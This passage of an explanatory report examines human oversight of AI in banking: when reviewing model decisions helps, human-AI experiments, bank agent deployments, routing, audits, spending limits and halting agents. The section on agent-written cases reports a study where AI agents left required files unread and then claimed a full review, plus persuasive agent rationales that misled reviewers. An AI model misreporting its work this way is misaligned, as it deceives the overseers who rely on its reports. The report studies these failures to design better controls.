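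The other 200 people whom the model wrongly rejected would get nothing, and they may be the ones who are least confident or speak the language least well. Applicants cannot contest a reason they have not been given, so this kind of review also needs refusal letters as specific as the American rules require.

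## Human review when AI is more capable than the reviewer

Checking every decision takes a lot of staff time, and it can make decisions worse once the model is good enough. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct decisions, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the model is wrong on 15% of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 90 of its 150 errors and reverses 42.5 of its 850 correct decisions, a net gain of 47.5 correct decisions. If the model is wrong on only 2%, the same reviewer corrects 12 of 20 errors and reverses 49 of 980 correct decisions, a net loss of 37.

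Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review adds correct decisions when

ec > (1 − e)w,

so when e is above w / (c + w). In this example the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%.

When a model is rarely wrong, reversing its correct decisions does more damage than missing its errors. If 2% of its decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error but also reverses 5% of the correct decisions would leave the bank with 29 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than the model alone. A reviewer who catches only 60% of the errors but reverses just 1% of the correct decisions would add about two. A bank with a good model may therefore benefit more from asking staff for strong evidence before they override it than from telling them to look harder for errors.

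### Costly errors, extra information and changing skill

In lending, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Using the earlier figures, the bank loses 4,700 on a default and earns 300 on a repaid loan. Suppose staff review 1,000 loans that the model would approve, of which 20 will default. If they refuse 49 good customers, the bank loses 14,700 in earnings, so they must catch at least four of the 20 defaults to cover it. If they catch 12, the bank gains a net 41,700. Review can therefore be profitable even when it lowers the number of correct decisions, but it would be very hard for someone reading a file to catch 60% of future defaults.

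Reviewers who have only the model's inputs have little to add. A banker who has visited the business may catch more errors and wrongly overrule the model less often, which lowers the break-even rate.

Reviewers can also get worse at catching errors as a model improves, because attention fades when errors are rare and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the reviewer in the example caught only 20% of the model's errors, the break-even rate would rise from 7.7% to 20%. Staff may also lose their judgement if they stop making ordinary decisions themselves. In a survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 55% of financial firms named loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI. Firms were more worried than regulators about loss of oversight and about "collective forgetting".

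### Experiments on people working with AI

The best recent summary of the experiments finds that people usually do better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

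People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that loss would be 3.5 points. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. A bank would also miss such a loss if it compared assisted staff only with unassisted staff.

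Vaccaro and colleagues included only generative AI and excluded simple predictive models, so their results apply better to an AI that drafts a credit report than to an ordinary credit score. Their 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI and found a similar loss of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the earlier analysis, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. We would expect this pattern from the break-even calculation.

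Results varied so much between experiments that the averages cannot predict the result at a particular bank. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The hypothesis fits the evidence from lenders, where staff seem most useful when they collect information the model lacks.

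Human reviewers can also improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test in which people checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, but people using it did better than the AI alone on most of them. They followed some of its mistakes but caught more than half. Checking a legal requirement against documents is more like checking for a missing payslip than forecasting whether someone will repay.

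### Bankers with the final say on investment advice

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested human review with bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans to other people. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default, and its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training.

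In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts as the AI, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. They first gave their own risk rating and advice on whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave their final advice. They did not see whether the AI would recommend investing. The researchers chose two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid ten euros for each correct one.

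The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But with only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. The bankers and the AI disagreed on 30% of recommendations, so a three-point drop implies that the bankers were right in about 45% of those disagreements, slightly worse than chance.

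That October and November, the researchers invited customers at two branches to invest. Each customer had 100 euros for each of ten loans and decided on every loan before and after receiving advice. At least one customer in ten would win a lottery that paid out on one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 customers, of whom 45 received the AI's advice, 42 received advice from a banker working with AI, and 43 received the same joint advice but were told only about the banker.

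Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the joint advice than the AI's. On the four loans for which both gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. The difference was largest for risky loans. Customers who did not know about the AI followed the advice about as often as those who did, so they seem to have been responding to the banker rather than to the combination of two kinds of expertise. After a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to emotional trust.

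The banker's presence made customers more likely to follow the advice but did not change its accuracy, which was seven out of ten loans in both versions. If customers follow advice 15.5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, they make about 10.9 more good choices and 4.7 more bad ones per 100 decisions, a net gain of 6.2. If the advice were right only 40% of the time, the same increase would produce a net loss of 3.1. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with the joint advice earned 45% higher payoffs, and warn that the benefit might not carry over to settings where the AI is unreliable.

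The joint advice was also less affected by individual mistakes than a real banker's advice would be, because customers received the recommendation that bankers had made most often for each loan. Customers were told that it came from one banker.

This was investment advice, and the customers made the final decision. A bank deciding whether to lend has nobody to persuade, so that benefit largely disappears. Persuasion could still help in fraud work, where an analyst may have to convince a customer that a payment is a scam. But people's reactions to AI advice may have changed since 2021. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 participants, people preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's when deciding how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

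### What AI agents do at banks in late 2026

The savings bank's AI produced a risk rating, but banks are now introducing AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multiple steps, such as searching records and writing a report. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced in August 2026 that it was giving agents to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, after a pilot with 150 employees. According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, the agents perform more than 70 tasks, using sources such as annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records. They write the first draft of a credit memo, the document that makes the case for a corporate loan.

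DBS says that credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and aims to cut this by at least 30%. Staff can ask the AI agents for more research and edit the draft. The chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told The Business Times that the credit manager makes the final decision. But Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era* reports that the bank expects its AI tools to develop from a copilot into an autopilot.

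Agents do similar preparatory work on alerts. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says they halve the time needed to research possible fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 2026). Like DBS's target, this figure is about speed and does not show whether decisions are better.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reports that firms have already used AI agents to carry out routine payment transactions within set limits, according to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*.

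It is hard to tell how common any of this is. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial firms said they were adopting agentic AI, but more than half of those firms were still running pilots. The figure among traditional institutions was 45%. These figures cover every kind of work, and firms may use "agentic" to mean different things. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend scepticism about adoption claims for that reason.

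The UK's official figures are out of date, and the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says a new survey is under way. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 2% of AI uses made decisions fully autonomously, as The Stack reported. Another 55% involved some automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those made a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones.

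### Reviewing a case that an agent has written

A loan officer who receives a score still has to read the file, but one who receives a finished memo from an AI agent can read the memo instead and see only the evidence the agent selected. If the agent missed a document, the officer may not be able to tell from the memo.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted defects. The tasks were not bank cases, so the rates could be quite different for a credit memo. A bank should still use its computer logs, not the agent's report, to check which files the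 agent opened.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that investigated fraud cases and could override a fraud model's assessment, giving its reasons. It found that a coherent rationale was a source of misplaced confidence and not a sign of better judgement. A human reviewing such a case has to judge the agent's override when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

Reviewers can miss an agent's errors even when they can see every step it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. When participants checked a long record of its actions, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

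Spot checks help less than one might expect. Suppose a memo draws on 40 documents and an AI agent has misread two. A reviewer who opens five at random has a 24% chance of picking at least one of those two. Reviewers would do better to start with the documents that could change the decision, such as the latest accounts or a letter about a lost contract.

In Liu's study, striking figures in the accounts prompted officers to find out more. If an AI agent condenses the accounts into a paragraph, the officer may never notice the figure that would have led to a phone call. But an agent could have retrieved Fowler Oldfield's original no-cash form, which NatWest's investigators never asked for. Agents also give relationship managers more time to visit customers, provided the bank does not fill that time with more memos to approve.

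### Alternatives to approving every case

Banks have several ways to supervise a capable system, and only the first has much evidence from people who do this work.

| Method | What people do | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | Accept or change every recommendation | Experiments with bankers, loan evaluators and fraud analysts |
| Routing | Decide only selected cases | Real people on general tasks, and simulated fraud analysts |
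| Sampling afterwards | Check some finished cases at random | Simulated audits of fraud data |
| Limits on authority | Set in advance what an agent may do | Uses reported by financial firms |
| Power to stop | Halt the system when it goes wrong | Expert opinion |

Reviewers can reasonably approve every case only if they know how often the system fails. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews, they did not check the source material. When told the true rate, every reviewer looked something up. The experiment did not test how well people search for errors when they are rare, as they would be at a bank with a good model.

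#### Routing

A bank can route cases to staff when the model's confidence is low or the decision is close to break-even. A method called learning to defer goes further and predicts whether the model or a particular member of staff is most likely to be right about each case. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of judging a payment correctly, one analyst has an 85% chance, and another, who knows the trade, has a 95% chance. The system sends the payment to the second analyst if that person has time.

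Learning these probabilities requires data on what each analyst would have decided on every past case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that fraud analysts see only a small share of payments, perhaps 5%, and that these are the hardest ones for the model. Their record on those cases is weak evidence of how they would do on the rest.

*FiFAR* (2023), a dataset connected with OpenL2D, a Feedzai project on learning to defer, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic fraud analysts with different biases. Its developers compared methods of routing cases in 300 test scenarios, which included limits on how many cases each analyst could handle. Such tests can identify the best method for analysts who behave as the simulation assumes, but they cannot show whether real analysts would become bored, change their behaviour when they realise they receive only hard cases, or respond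 to a bonus.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested routing with real people, though not bank staff. The AI was wrong on 76 (62%) of the 122 questions it was least confident about, so its confidence was a good guide to where it needed help. But assistance based on the AI's likeliest answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI got right and by only five points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. This strengthens the case for having staff decide before they see the model's answer.

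#### Sampling afterwards

A bank can use random checks to decide whether it still needs to review every case. *Counting the Bandages* sets the threshold at about 3/q checked cases in a row with no errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate were q, the chance of so many clean cases would be about 5%.

At the break-even rate of 7.7%, that means about 39 clean cases. But at the prices above, missing a bad loan costs almost 16 times as much as refusing a good one, so the break-even rate for approved loans falls to about 0.5% and the bank needs about 570 clean cases. It would also have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default, and by then it might have a new model.

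*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) addresses the problem of outdated evidence in fraud work. Under its method, a bank automates decisions only in score ranges where recent random audits show an acceptable risk, and people review the rest. In tests on three public datasets, with simulated audits and no change in fraud patterns, the method automated between 67% and 84% of cases. The total review workload was still 24% to 46%, more than the share of cases left for people to decide. The method therefore saves less work than the automation rate suggests, and audits cannot recover a stolen payment that has already gone through.

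#### Limits and the power to stop

A limit can cap the loss from an error that nobody notices. If an agent may release payments of up to 500 euros each and no more than 20,000 euros a day, its bad decisions can lose at most 20,000 euros a day. The daily limit is essential because a fraudster could get around the per-payment limit by splitting a payment of 4,000 euros into eight of 500.

In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a framework of this kind, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It covers what an agent may do, when a person must step in, and what the firm records. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for actions that include initiating payments and approving credit applications. It is a proposal, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management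 guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS issued separate guidelines on AI risk in October 2026, which start to take effect a year later, and that it plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, Tan (2026) reports that Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has asked why a bank would give an AI agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. Menon was talking about wealth management, but the argument is at least as strong for payments. An employee who misjudges one type of payment might wrongly release a few dozen in a day, while an agent making the same mistake could release thousands. Tighter limits may therefore be sensible even for an agent that makes fewer mistakes per case.

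Someone also needs the power to stop the system. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot at the time and can compound if it keeps working. If an agent wrongly releases 30 payments an hour and the bank learns of it from customers' complaints two days later, 1,440 payments will have gone out before anyone can stop it. An automatic halt, triggered for example by a sudden rise in payments to new accounts, could stop the agent within minutes, although it would sometimes delay honest customers' payments.

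A bank will stop an AI system only if it can manage without it for a while. If it has cut the fraud team from 100 analysts to 10 because AI agents handle most alerts, stopping the agents leaves those 10 with the work of 100. To prepare, the bank could keep a simpler set of rules ready to take over and have staff decide some ordinary cases without AI every week so that they remember how.
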